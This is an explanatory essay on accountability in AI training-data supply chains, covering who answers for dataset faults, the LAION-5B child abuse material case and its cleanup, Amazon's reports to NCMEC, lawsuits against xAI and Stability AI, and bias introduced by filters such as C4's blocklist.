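**Many hands.** Nissenbaum observed that the most visible causes of a mishap are often far from where anyone made the decisions. The customer heard one sentence from the helpline, but the choices behind it were spread over several years and companies. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue that the problem is worse across a supply chain than within a single organisation. Typically nobody controls the whole chain, and a party may know little about others even one or two steps away. They call this limit the accountability horizon.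 The research group doesn't know that the insurer exists, and the insurer has never heard of the blocklist. According to a review of the article published on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, most proposed rules nevertheless assume that a single party has the power to control the system.

People in the middle of a supply chain often think problems are someone else's responsibility. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers and found that they often saw the questions in ethics guidelines as outside their agency, capability or responsibility. The sample is too small to show how common this attitude is, but modular work would plausibly encourage it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) warns that each party may take responsibility only for the component it directly controls and ignore harms elsewhere.

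Some of the loss is deliberate, so *No One to Blame* (2026), a framework for classifying failures of accountability, lists blame deflection separately from gaps between organisations. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder gives the example of OpenAI, which disavowed accountability for data labellers' pay and conditions because a subcontractor had employed them. He compares this to Nike's early response to criticism of the sweatshops that made its shoes.

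Programmers have long treated some bugs as inevitable and therefore nobody's fault. Any collection of twelve million posts will contain bad ones and lack some good ones, but that doesn't excuse the research group for this particular gap. Cooper and colleagues point out that what counts as inevitable changes as tools improve. Software can now sort far more posts than anyone could read, and a person could have read a hundred of the discarded ones in about seventeen minutes, at ten seconds each.

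**The computer as scapegoat.** Nissenbaum compares blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The insurer does something similar if it tells the customer that "the AI" gave her bad advice. If the developer had promised that 94% of the model's answers would be right, it might describe hers as one of the expected 6%, but people decided that a 6% error rate was acceptable and that some of the errors could be on medical questions. Data can also be a scapegoat. Researchers commonly attribute a model's unfairness to biased training data. Cooper and colleagues consider this better than calling the unfairness unavoidable, but whoever chose the data still has to explain that choice.

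Nissenbaum saw software companies claiming ever stronger property rights in their products while disclaiming responsibility for what the products did. The broker's licence might do the same by forbidding the developer to show the archive to anyone and promising nothing about its contents. An outside auditor then can't inspect the data, and the developer has no claim against the broker if something is wrong with it. The two clauses reinforce each other, because faults in a secret dataset are hard to prove.

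Blaming a bug or a scapegoat is usually a bad excuse, and a persistent questioner can get past it. Many hands and one-sided contracts are more serious obstacles, because the questioner may not know whom to ask or may have no way to make them reply. As a remedy, people have argued for several simple rules, each of which would always make the same party answerable.

### The developer's last choice

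The most popular candidate is the developer, and the argument for it goes like this:

1. A dataset harms nobody until someone trains a model on it.
2. The developer freely decides whether to do so, after everyone else has finished with the data.
3. Whoever makes the last free choice before a harm answers for it, and nobody who chose earlier does.
4. So the developer answers for all the harm that the dataset leads to.

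Taken literally, this reasoning means the developer doesn't answer for the dataset, because the insurer chose later. A defender can reply that only choices about the data count, and that the developer made the last of those. That is a sensible repair, but the developer then answers for the dataset because it controls what the model learns from, not because it chose last.

A dataset can also cause harm before anyone trains a model on it. If the archive includes a member's account of her abortion under her usual username, selling the archive to three companies wrongs her even if none of them uses it.

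The weakest step is the claim that a later choice removes responsibility for earlier ones. Suppose the broker knew about the blocklist and told the developer that the archive covered health questions thoroughly. The developer chose freely to buy, but on false information. The developer is answerable for knowingly relying on a stranger's word, and the broker is still answerable for the lie. Two parties can be fully answerable for two different choices, so one party's accepting responsibility doesn't reduce the other's.

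Still, the argument is right that the developer has a duty nobody else can perform for it. As with Olmo, only tests of the trained model can reveal what it learned, so the developer must answer for how it tested the model, whatever its suppliers did or concealed. In the helpline case, the developer ran no medical tests, even though the model had learned from a forum full of medical questions.

### The curator's selection

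Another argument starts from the fact that somebody chose what went into the dataset:

1. To keep some records and discard others, a curator has to treat some features of a record as reasons to keep it.
2. Treating a feature as a reason is a value judgement.
3. People are answerable for whatever reflects their value judgements.
4. So the curator is answerable for the selection.

Smith would accept the claim about value judgements, since it is close to her own theory. Even filtering that might seem purely technical can involve such a judgement. Removing exact duplicates expresses no opinion about family or debt, but it assumes that a view a thousand members posted in identical words deserves no more weight than one a single member posted. That may well be the right decision, and the group could justify it in a sentence, but it is still proper to ask the group for that justification.

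A better objection is that the curator doesn't know how people will use the data. The same abusive posts can train a chatbot to insult people or a filter to block insults. On this view, the research group made a general-purpose material, as a steel mill does, and can't answer for everything people make with it.

Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, give reasons to doubt the comparison. They write that most painters, writers and programmers worked without thinking about how software might later use what they made. Training datasets, by contrast, are compiled and structured for models to learn from. The non-profit LAION, for example, curated the image datasets that another group used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Lee and colleagues conclude that courts have to consider curators' potential liability separately from that of the organisations that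 train models. They are writing about copyright and don't say who should be liable, but their description of curators' work applies to other harms.

A curator who builds a dataset expressly for training can't claim that training was an unforeseeable use of it. How much else the curator should foresee depends on the dataset. Whoever crawled the forum may have been serving historians and search engines as well as AI developers, and so had little idea how the posts would be used. The research group knew that someone would train a language model on an advice forum, and could have expected people to ask that model for advice. The labelling firm knew the most, because it marked the answers that a model should imitate.

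Copyright law also makes it awkward for curators to deny that they made choices. In the United States, a collection can qualify as an original work because of how its author selected or arranged the contents. Lee and colleagues note that this can cover training datasets. A curator who claims ownership on that basis can't also say the selection was mechanical.

The argument therefore shows that curators are answerable for their selections, but not that they are to blame for what follows. If the research group had published its blocklist with a warning that the archive was unreliable on health, it would have answered in advance for much of what went wrong. The developer might also have changed the selection. According to Lee and colleagues, developers sometimes pause training to revise a dataset after seeing test results, and a developer that does this becomes a curator of its own data.

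### The broker as carrier

Brokers, however, can argue that they have nothing to answer for, on the grounds that a party answers only for its own choices and a broker makes none about what the records contain. It receives them finished and passes them on.

The comparison with carriers helps brokers less than it seems to. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of redress in AI supply chains, lists risk outsourcing and liability avoidance among the forces that affect people's chances of getting it, and a broker could call itself a mere carrier for both purposes. Under European Union data protection law, a company can also be responsible for personal data it cannot access. Cobbe and colleagues report that the EU's Court of Justice has treated companies as controllers of such data, with the main legal responsibility for it, because they influenced its processing. This doesn't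 show that a data broker owes anyone compensation.

A broker can reply that the Court also limits responsibility. Companies are typically not controllers for parts of the chain they don't influence, and a broker had no influence over what members wrote in 2009. This is a good reply about the posts themselves, and it would nearly settle the matter for a company that only stored sealed files.

But the broker of the forum archive chose what to put in the bundle and what to tell buyers, and those choices determined what the developer believed it was buying. The broker's position after the sale matters too, because only the broker knew all three customers. If one of the other two had already complained that the archive gave bad medical advice, the developer could have heard about it only from the broker. Once the broker knew of the complaint, it could no longer say that the archive's contents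 were someone else's responsibility.

### Four criteria

None of these arguments shows that one party answers for everything, but together they suggest what to look for when something goes wrong with a dataset.

**Knowledge** matters because ignorance can excuse a party from blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes the idea that people deserve praise or blame for something only if they meet some condition of awareness. But if only actual knowledge counted, every party would have a reason not to examine the dataset, so the criterion has to include what a competent party in that position would have found out.

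**Control** is the power to change the data or its use. It is the part of the argument from the developer's last choice that remains after setting aside the order of the choices. Control needn't belong to the party that did the work. A customer that dictates the instructions for raters controls the ratings without marking any answers itself. Cobbe and colleagues add that power in these chains is uneven, since a small firm depends far more on a large provider than the provider does on the firm.

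**Benefit** is one ground for holding a party responsible, and it addresses Nissenbaum's complaint about ownership without liability. It seems unfair for one party to keep the profit from a dataset while strangers are harmed by it. Profit alone is a weak ground for blame, because someone can profit innocently, but it is a fair reason to ask a party to contribute to repairs.

**Cheapest prevention** assigns responsibility to whoever could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost. Lawyers associate this test with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. It aims to reduce future harm, regardless of who was at fault. Cooper and colleagues reason similarly when they recommend strict liability for those best placed to prevent harm. They argue that it would shift the victims' "bad luck" to people who can do something about it.

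*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes a similar list for AI supply chains: contribution, knowledge, control and preventive capacity. Contribution is less useful for datasets because it includes almost everyone, even the member whose 2011 post comforted a stranger. Benefit at least separates her from the companies that sold the post.

Applied to the helpline case, the four criteria often disagree:

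| What went wrong | Who knew or should have known | Who had control | Who gained most | Who could have prevented it most cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The blocklist removed posts about pain after childbirth | Research group | Research group | Developer | Research group, by reading some discarded posts |
| Raters followed instructions to prefer definite answers | Labelling firm | Labelling firm | Developer | Labelling firm, by changing the instructions |
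| The broker kept a customer's complaint to itself | Broker | Broker | Broker | Broker, by sending an email |
| The helpline answered medical questions | Insurer and developer | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer, by passing such calls to staff |

Responsibility for the broker's silence is easy to assign, since every criterion points to the broker. The table leaves out a harder case, in which each choice was harmless by itself. A preference for definite answers might have produced good advice if the archive had contained detailed posts about childbirth. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that some risks arise only when the work of several parties is combined. In that case, neither the research group nor the labelling firm could have known about the danger, and the cheapest prevention was probably the medical test that the developer didn't run.

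When the criteria conflict, which ones matter most depends partly on why someone is asking. Knowledge and control matter most for deciding whom to blame. Someone who wants an explanation should ask whoever had control, even if that party acted reasonably. For deciding who should pay, it matters more who benefited and who could easily have prevented the problem, though the law doesn't always follow these criteria.

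The blocklist is the most troublesome case, and many free web corpora resemble it. The research group had the knowledge and the control, and could have found the fault in minutes, but it gave the archive away. If it had to pay for every harm that followed, it would probably stop publishing datasets, and outsiders would lose one of the few kinds of training data they can inspect. The developer gained far more, but to find the same fault it would have had to obtain the original crawl and repeat the filtering. But one party can pay for a check that another carries out. The developer could pay the research group to read its discarded posts, and the other two customers would benefit from the same seventeen minutes of work.

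## Illegal and harmful material passed down the chain

Photographs of child sexual abuse get into training datasets because they circulate on ordinary websites and crawlers copy whatever they find there. A curator can often give a decent reason for a filter that turned out badly, but no one can give one for including these images. When someone discovers them, everyone agrees that the content is wrong, and the dispute is over who knew about it and who was responsible for checking.

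### A dataset made of links

The best-documented case is LAION-5B, a free web dataset of about 5.85 billion entries. LAION, the non-profit whose datasets were used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, assembled it in 2022 from Common Crawl, a free public crawl of the web. Each entry contains an image's web address, its caption and some automatic scores, including an estimate of how likely the image is to be "unsafe", which mostly means pornographic. The dataset doesn't include the images themselves, so developers have to download them from those addresses to train a model.

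LAION (2024) disclaims responsibility for whatever the links in its dataset lead to, and stresses that it never distributed an image. But David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told 404 Media (*Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*, 2023) that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset certainly had illegal images, unless they had taken extraordinary precautions. Possessing such files is a federal crime in the United States, but the legal status of a list of links is unclear. Developers therefore had illegal files on their own disks that they had not selected, even though the curator that selected the entries may have held nothing illegal.

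LAION had tried to keep the material out by using an image-recognition model to compare each picture with a list of unwanted terms. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel said some of the terms were poor choices. "Underaged", for example, is a legal concept that such a model is unlikely to recognise in a picture. He said that if LAION had consulted a child-safety organisation, it could have removed every image already on the lists of known abuse material.

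Several people had reason to suspect a problem well before anyone measured it. In 2021 LAION's lead engineer wrote in a public chat that the team had tried to remove illegal images but couldn't guarantee it had got them all. In August 2022 a user of Hugging Face, the site that hosted the dataset, reported an entry whose caption suggested child abuse. According to 404 Media, one of the dataset's engineers replied seven months later that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that developers were discussing at least some of the images in online forums from April 2023. But Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist wrote that people had spent a lot of time looking for such material and had found none.

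That was weak reassurance, because hardly anyone could check properly. Searching for these images is illegal for most people in the United States, even for research, so a developer who opened suspicious links to check them would have risked committing a crime.

### How the Stanford researchers searched

The Stanford Internet Observatory began its search in about September 2023, after an outside researcher said he had found suspicious content and couldn't get anyone to act on it. It mainly used hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Microsoft's PhotoDNA service uses perceptual fingerprints, which stay similar when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. The researchers sent PhotoDNA the addresses of images, and the service fetched and checked them. The first sample produced no matches.

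The team then used captions and LAION's "unsafe" scores to choose entries that were more likely to be illegal. When PhotoDNA found a match, they sent the image's address to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view such images. The staff discarded false matches and images of people whose age they couldn't judge.

The researchers used the confirmed images to find more by looking up the pictures with the closest embeddings, which LAION had published. This produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates to check with PhotoDNA. For images that were on no list, they used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, and sent its strongest results to the Canadian centre. Finally, they compared the exact fingerprints in LAION's files with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that collects reports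 of abuse material. An exact fingerprint no longer matches if any detail of the file changes, but the comparison still found some matches among LAION's billions of entries. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that the researchers never viewed the images.

The resulting report, Thiel (2023), *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), of which outside parties confirmed 1,008. Thiel considered this an undercount because about 30% of the links his team checked were already dead, and developers who downloaded the images in 2022 would have got some that had since vanished. He guessed that the true number could be two to five times what he found.

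### Withdrawal and cleaning

LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023, the day before the report came out. In its notice, LAION cited a "zero tolerance policy" and said, after a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, that European data protection law required immediate deletion of the material (LAION, 2023). It also urged everyone who held a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links.

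The organisation complained that it had heard about the findings from Bloomberg only a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. It wanted Stanford to tell the responsible organisation first and give it time to act, as security researchers generally do. The complaint seems fair, since only the curator could withdraw the original. But the organisation had taken seven months to answer the earlier user report, so a private warning wouldn't necessarily have produced a quick response.

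If LAION had corrected its dataset by deleting only the illegal links, anyone with an old copy could have compared the two and obtained a directory of abuse images. LAION therefore deleted many other entries as well. Re-LAION-5B, released on 30 August 2024, comes in two versions. One leaves out about 65 million entries that had both a very high "unsafe" score and a suspicious caption, and the other leaves out about 176 million, including most pornography. Because the illegal links are hidden among tens of millions of others, people who still have the old dataset can remove everything that is missing from the new one without learning which links were illegal.

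To find the illegal links, LAION used 16.2 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, along with others from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had confirmed. LAION calls this an upper limit and says it refutes claims that the dataset contained many thousands, but the limit applies only to images that these organisations had already catalogued. Many of the 2,236 links were probably dead by then, and the number of uncatalogued images is unknown.

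LAION also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose private information about children. None of the linked images was illegal, and LAION could confirm the problem in only some of them. Thiel said that intimate photographs of adults posted without consent were common in LAION-5B. No list of fingerprints exists for most of those photographs or for images like the ones Human Rights Watch reported, so a curator has to act on complaints or exclude whole categories of image.

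The cleaned release shows that a non-profit could have filtered the original dataset better. LAION was already working with the Internet Watch Foundation before the scandal, and it obtained the other lists it needed within about four months of the withdrawal. It now recommends that anyone building datasets from the web use such lists.

### Copies and models already made

Withdrawing LAION-5B had no effect on copies already downloaded. LAION had no list of the people who held them, so it had to rely on a website notice and press coverage to warn them. The new versions require users to give their contact details and affiliation, which should make it easier to warn them next time. The broker of the forum archive could have reached all three customers in an afternoon.

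Deleting a link doesn't change what a model has already learned, and Thiel argued that most of the harm came from the models. He particularly wanted sites to stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards. Version 1.5 itself stayed on Hugging Face until 29 August 2024, more than eight months after the report. The company Runway removed it a few days after a Berkeley researcher asked why it was still available. Runway called this a planned retirement of old research models, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. By then people had probably built thousands of other models from it, which Runway couldn't withdraw.

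It isn't clear how much the illegal images contributed to what the models could do. Thiel writes that a model can produce abuse images by combining what it has learned about children and about adult sexual activity, both of which it can learn from legal pictures. The illegal images probably still had some influence, especially where the same victim's picture appeared repeatedly. A scan of LAION-5B would have kept the victims' photographs from being used, but it might not have stopped the models from producing new abuse images.

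Thiel therefore blamed the developers separately for training the first models on a broad part of the dataset that included both children and pornography. They could easily have avoided this by dropping every image to which LAION had given a high "unsafe" score, since most of the illegal images LAION later identified scored above 0.99. Stability AI, which helped to fund both the dataset and Stable Diffusion, replied that its models used a filtered subset, that it had tuned them further to reduce bad behaviour, and that Runway had released version 1.5. Outsiders can't tell from this reply what the filter removed.

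Google's audit of LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller dataset, suggests that a developer could have noticed the danger. Its researchers found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. They judged the dataset unfit for public use, and Google says it never released the model trained on it. LAION had advised against using its datasets in commercial products, which counts in its favour, but less so because one of its funders made such products.

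### Amazon's reports

Developers now scan much more of their data, but the resulting reports can be misread. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports of abuse material that companies had marked as related to generative AI, about 380,000 of them from Amazon. The New York Times presented the total as a flood of AI-generated images, and a press release for a Senate bill cited its article.

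In January 2026 a Bloomberg investigation, republished as The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, found that none of the material Amazon reported was AI-generated. Amazon had been comparing data it planned to train on with fingerprints of photographs of real victims, and it removed any matches before training. Almost all the matches, 99.97%, were in what Amazon calls "non-proprietary training data". The company said this data came from outside sources, including the public web, but didn't say whether it had bought or licensed any of it.

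Amazon had deliberately set its threshold for a match very low, and it acknowledged a high rate of false positives. Whoever runs a scan with perceptual fingerprints decides how similar two pictures must be to count as a match. A low threshold catches altered copies of illegal images but also catches innocent ones. The 380,000 figure therefore can't be treated as a count of illegal images in Amazon's data, and nobody outside the company knows how many there were.

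A loose setting is sensible for cleaning a dataset, where a false match removes one harmless picture out of billions, but much less so for reporting, where each false match can waste an investigator's time. Amazon could perhaps have removed every possible match and reported only the close ones. Its lawyers may have been wary of that, since American companies must report apparent abuse material once they know of it, and reporting everything was the safest course for the company.

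The larger complaint is that investigators couldn't use the reports. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's tipline, told Bloomberg that they contained almost nothing about where the material came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online. Without a web address, NCMEC can't get a picture taken down, and the police can't look for the person who posted it. Stanford's findings were far more useful for this because every entry in LAION-5B included a link the researchers could pass on.

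Amazon says it couldn't have done better. In a statement to Engadget for *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, it said it had warned NCMEC in 2024, when it set up the reporting channel, that it wouldn't have enough information for usable reports because the data came from third parties. It said it kept the channel separate so that these reports wouldn't get in the way of better ones.

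This explanation may account for the missing addresses, but not for the other omissions. NCMEC told the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn that the reports also left out the file and its fingerprint, both of which Amazon must have had when it made the match. "They choose not to give detail," NCMEC wrote, according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. NCMEC also said it had learned of the false positives only a week earlier. McNulty added that other companies' AI-related reports were few but contained enough detail for the police to act on. The comparison is imperfect, because companies don't publish how much data they scan or how strictly they match, but it suggests that developers can keep such details.

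Pfefferkorn faulted NCMEC as well as Amazon. NCMEC's form had a single box for "Generative AI", which companies ticked for anything from a generated picture to an old photograph in a training dataset, and NCMEC had known about the ambiguity for at least a year. But she pointed out that Amazon could have cleared up the confusion with a few sentences explaining what it was scanning and how loosely it matched.

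Even if Amazon is right that it lacked the origin details, it chose to acquire data without them. A developer can ask a supplier to keep the address of every record, and can refuse data without one. If the supplier never recorded the addresses, nobody can recover them after a match. Amazon's published statements don't mention warning the suppliers. If a supplier gave the same files to other developers, Amazon's scan protected its own models but didn't change those developers' copies.

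### Who should scan, and how often

American law, as NCMEC describes it, requires online services to report abuse material they become aware of. It doesn't require them to look for it, and it doesn't specify what a report must contain. A developer that never scans therefore has nothing to report and avoids the publicity that embarrassed Amazon, which scanned for the material and removed it. Pfefferkorn noted that at least one other AI company seemed to be acting far more carelessly.

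Developers' attitudes have nevertheless changed. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they scan training data and have reported suspected material. Meta and Anthropic also scan theirs. Anthropic said it has not reported any from its data, and Meta wouldn't say whether it had found any. A data scientist at Thorn described a big shift over the previous year in the number of companies asking for help with cleaning datasets.

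Scanning is most efficient when the curator does it, because one check protects everyone who uses the dataset. The same applies to a broker that holds the files and sells them to several customers. But the curator's check can't fully replace the developer's. If the dataset consists of links, the developer downloads the images later, and the content at an address may have changed by then. The lists of known material also grow. Re-LAION reflects what two organisations knew in July 2024, and an image nobody had catalogued then might be listed today. Anyone who keeps a dataset for years should scan it again, and if the new scan finds something, the people who received earlier copies need to know.

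The effort of checking is a weak excuse for a large company, since software does nearly all the work, but a better one for a small research group. Child-protection organisations are understandably careful about who gets their lists, and PhotoDNA's default limit was about five images a second when Thiel used it. Checking all of LAION-5B at that rate would take about 37 years, so Thiel narrowed his search. LAION has proposed a joint scheme that would give more dataset builders access to the lists.

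### The suits against xAI and Stability AI

Victims have so far mostly sued the companies that make the models. In March 2026 three teenagers from Tennessee sued two companies in Elon Musk's xAI group, now called SpaceXAI, in federal court in California. According to Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), xAI knowingly released an image generator, Grok, that could turn real photographs of children into abuse material. Three of the suit's thirteen claims rest on Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets victims of such material sue for damages, and another alleges that xAI profited from a sex-trafficking venture. The rest are state-law claims, including defective design, negligence, public nuisance and misuse of the plaintiffs' likenesses.

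The complaint mostly concerns what Grok produced and how xAI marketed it, but it also alleges that filtering sexual and abusive content out of training data is standard in the industry. If a court agreed, a developer that did not filter its data this way would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care. The practices that Amazon, Google and others described to Bloomberg would help the plaintiffs prove that such filtering is standard.

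The plaintiffs' lawyers amended the complaint in July 2026 to add two more victims and a new defendant, Stability AI. According to Lieff Cabraser's summary, the complaint alleges that Stability AI trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on a dataset known to contain abuse material, and later dropped stronger safeguards because they had made a version unpopular. The complaint also alleges that the app used on the Tennessee plaintiffs' photographs relied on Stability AI's tools, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). Stability AI told NPR that it has robust safeguards and that any suggestion that safety isn't a top priority was "categorically wrong".

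Neither LAION nor any other maker or seller of a dataset is a defendant. The plaintiffs may have practical reasons for this, since LAION is a small non-profit that distributed links, while the two companies have money and can change their models. The case is therefore unlikely to settle what a curator owes to victims. Stability AI could still cite LAION's failures in its defence.

Timing could make the claim about the dataset hard to prove. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* reports the allegation that Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.0 knowing it had trained the model on abuse material. Version 2 was out by November 2022, more than a year before Stanford published its findings, so the plaintiffs would need evidence that the company knew earlier. They could more easily show that it knew from December 2023 onwards, and ask what it did about the models already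 in circulation.

A separate class action, filed in August 2026, alleges more directly that xAI trained Grok on images of child sexual abuse. The lead plaintiff is a survivor whose abuser distributed images of her online when she was a small child. She also relies on Masha's Law and seeks to represent thousands of victims. Part of the reasoning, according to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos*, is that Grok's terms of service allow anything posted on the social network X to become training material, so abuse images posted there probably did. The complaint further alleges that xAI reuses Grok's own abusive outputs as training data, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. The inference from the terms of service is plausible, but only xAI's records could show what was in the training data. If the allegation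 is true, xAI can hardly blame a supplier, because its own group hosted the posts, collected them and trained the model.

xAI has meanwhile tried to place responsibility at the other end of the chain. In July 2026 it sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly using Grok to generate abuse material, the first such case against a user, as Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports. The man may well deserve to lose, but his guilt wouldn't settle whether xAI should have filtered its data or limited what Grok could produce.

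No court is known to have ruled on the merits of either suit over child abuse material. The latest reported decisions are from another class action, by women suing xAI over sexual deepfakes of themselves. In July 2026 a federal judge in California let them remain anonymous. On 28 September a judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

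## When bias in a dataset counts as a fault

Nobody defends the abuse photographs in LAION-5B, but most of what people call bias in training data is lawful, and the parties may not agree that anything is wrong with it. Pierson and Wang report in *China wants to shape what the World's AI knows* that in 2023, researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology complained that ChatGPT produced "biased commentary about China" and noted that it would not evade political questions. A Western tester would probably have called evasion the fault. Anyone who complains of bias has to say what the dataset should have contained instead, and can appeal to how someone described it, what the buyer wanted it for, or the law.

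### Three standards

A dataset fails the population standard if it differs from the population that its curator or seller said it represents. If a group wrote a share *p* of that population's text and a share *q* of the dataset, the ratio *q*/*p* measures how well the dataset represents the group. Suppose members over sixty wrote 30% of the posts on the advice forum but 12% of those in the forum archive, because other members seldom voted their posts up. The ratio is 0.4, and a broker who called the archive representative of the forum was wrong. The same archive would pass if the broker had called it a collection of the forum's most popular posts, so a seller can meet this standard by claiming less about the dataset.

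A dataset fails the purpose standard if it doesn't suit the buyer's intended use. A dataset of half abusive and half ordinary posts grossly misrepresents the forum they came from, but it suits a buyer who is building an abuse filter.

A dataset fails the legal standard if it breaks a norm set by law. Some laws apply to the data itself. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes Chinese rules that require lawful sources for generative AI data. American employment discrimination law governs decisions about workers and applicants, so a file of old job applications can't break it until someone uses the file to choose among new applicants.

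The Linguistic Data Consortium's *People's Daily* dataset easily passes the population standard but fails the purpose standard for many buyers. The Consortium, which distributes language data, obtained the newspaper's archive for research use in the 1990s. The archive is excellent material for a linguist studying journalistic Mandarin. A developer who used it to teach a chatbot what Chinese people think of their government would get a very misleading chatbot. The developer couldn't accuse the Consortium of hiding anything, because the catalogue entry states plainly that the Chinese government publishes the newspaper.

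### How filters create slant

Filters can make a dataset unrepresentative without anyone intending it. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a free web corpus of about 156 billion tokens. Its makers started from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl and, among other steps, dropped every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to keep obscenities out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

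Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 with and without the list to find out what it had removed. It had cut about 30 million of 395 million pages. They sorted 100,000 of the removed pages by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, holding 31% of the sampled pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. In a small sample that the researchers read, 22% of the pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive. Although the list was arguably right about most of the pages, it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage that a person would have kept.

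Dodge and colleagues also estimated each page's dialect, using a statistical model trained by other researchers on 60 million tweets. The list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. These rates are alarming, but African American English would have been scarce even without the list. It made up 0.07% of the pages in the finished corpus, and without the list the share would have been only about 0.11%. Most of the scarcity must have come from earlier steps or from the measurement itself. A model trained on tweets would probably classify a Black author's formal essay as White-aligned English.

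Whether C4 fails the population standard depends on what its makers promised. It is a poor sample of the world's English speakers. In a sample of its web addresses, servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the pages, and servers in India hosted only 3.4% as many as those in the United States. A server's location is only a rough guide to where an author lives. But C4's makers set out to collect clean, natural English, and someone who objects to the result is partly objecting to their idea of "clean".

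"High quality" is an even vaguer description. OpenAI filtered web pages for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, by scoring how closely they resembled Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. They chose school newspapers because they could match each school to census figures for its area.

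In a regression on 968 of the schools, articles from a wholly rural county scored about 7 percentage points lower than those from a wholly urban one, other things being equal. A doubling of local home values was associated with a 1-point higher score, as was a 17-point increase in the share of adults with degrees. These effects were modest, and all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Scores differed far more by subject. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the election scored 35 points higher than those about food.

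The filter's scores did not track accuracy. Gururangan and colleagues scored about 9,900 articles from reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones, and found no significant difference between the two groups. For essays from an English-language exam, the question the candidate answered predicted the score much better than the examiners' marks did. The filter would have suited a developer who wanted text resembling Wikipedia, but it would have been little help to one who wanted truthful or well-argued text. The researchers conclude that no corpus is truly general-purpose, because the right selection depends on how the text will be used.

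### A faithful copy of a slanted web

A dataset can match its stated population closely and still have a slant, because the population has one. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents six studies that support the conclusion that government control of the media already affects what language models write, through their training data. Pierson and Wang report that when the researchers asked chatbots questions such as "Is China an autocracy?", the answers were far more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

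The team also looked for state media in CulturaX, an open web corpus. A companion page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, explains the method. They split each Chinese document into runs of five words and compared these with the runs in two collections, one of state-scripted news articles and one from a Communist Party study app. They counted a document as a match if its similarity to either collection was at least 0.2, where 0 means no shared runs and 1 means the same runs in the same proportions. This threshold includes partial copies, but it may also include critical documents that quote an official statement at length.

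The researchers couldn't run the same search on commercial chatbots' training data, which is undisclosed, so their claim about those models is based on the chatbots' answers and on what an open corpus contains. The claim is still plausible, because a crawler can copy only what censors have left online.

A curator who describes such a corpus as Chinese-language web pages has described it correctly, but it is a bad source to rely on alone for a chatbot that answers political questions. The developer is best placed to deal with this, by adding other sources and asking the finished model the same questions in two languages.

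### Corpora offered for their values

Some providers advertise the bias in their datasets. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory designed WanJuan, a collection covering history, law, sport, medicine and current events, to align with "mainstream Chinese values". It is available in Chinese, Arabic, Korean, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese. The Decoder's *CCP releases politically approved LLM dataset with 50 billion tokens* describes another collection, which developers can download from the Chinese internet regulator's website after registering. Both collections are free rather than sold, and the provider gains influence instead of money. A government plan published in 2026 calls for China to share its datasets worldwide.

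Developers outside China also offer datasets for the values they contain. The harmlessness part of Anthropic's hh-rlhf, for example, is useful because it favours safer replies. The parties also disagree about which selection counts as slanted. DeepSeek's developers describe filtering out "subjective biases", and according to Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 15*, their only example is bias from American culture. The developers would call the result more neutral, though many of their critics would say the opposite.

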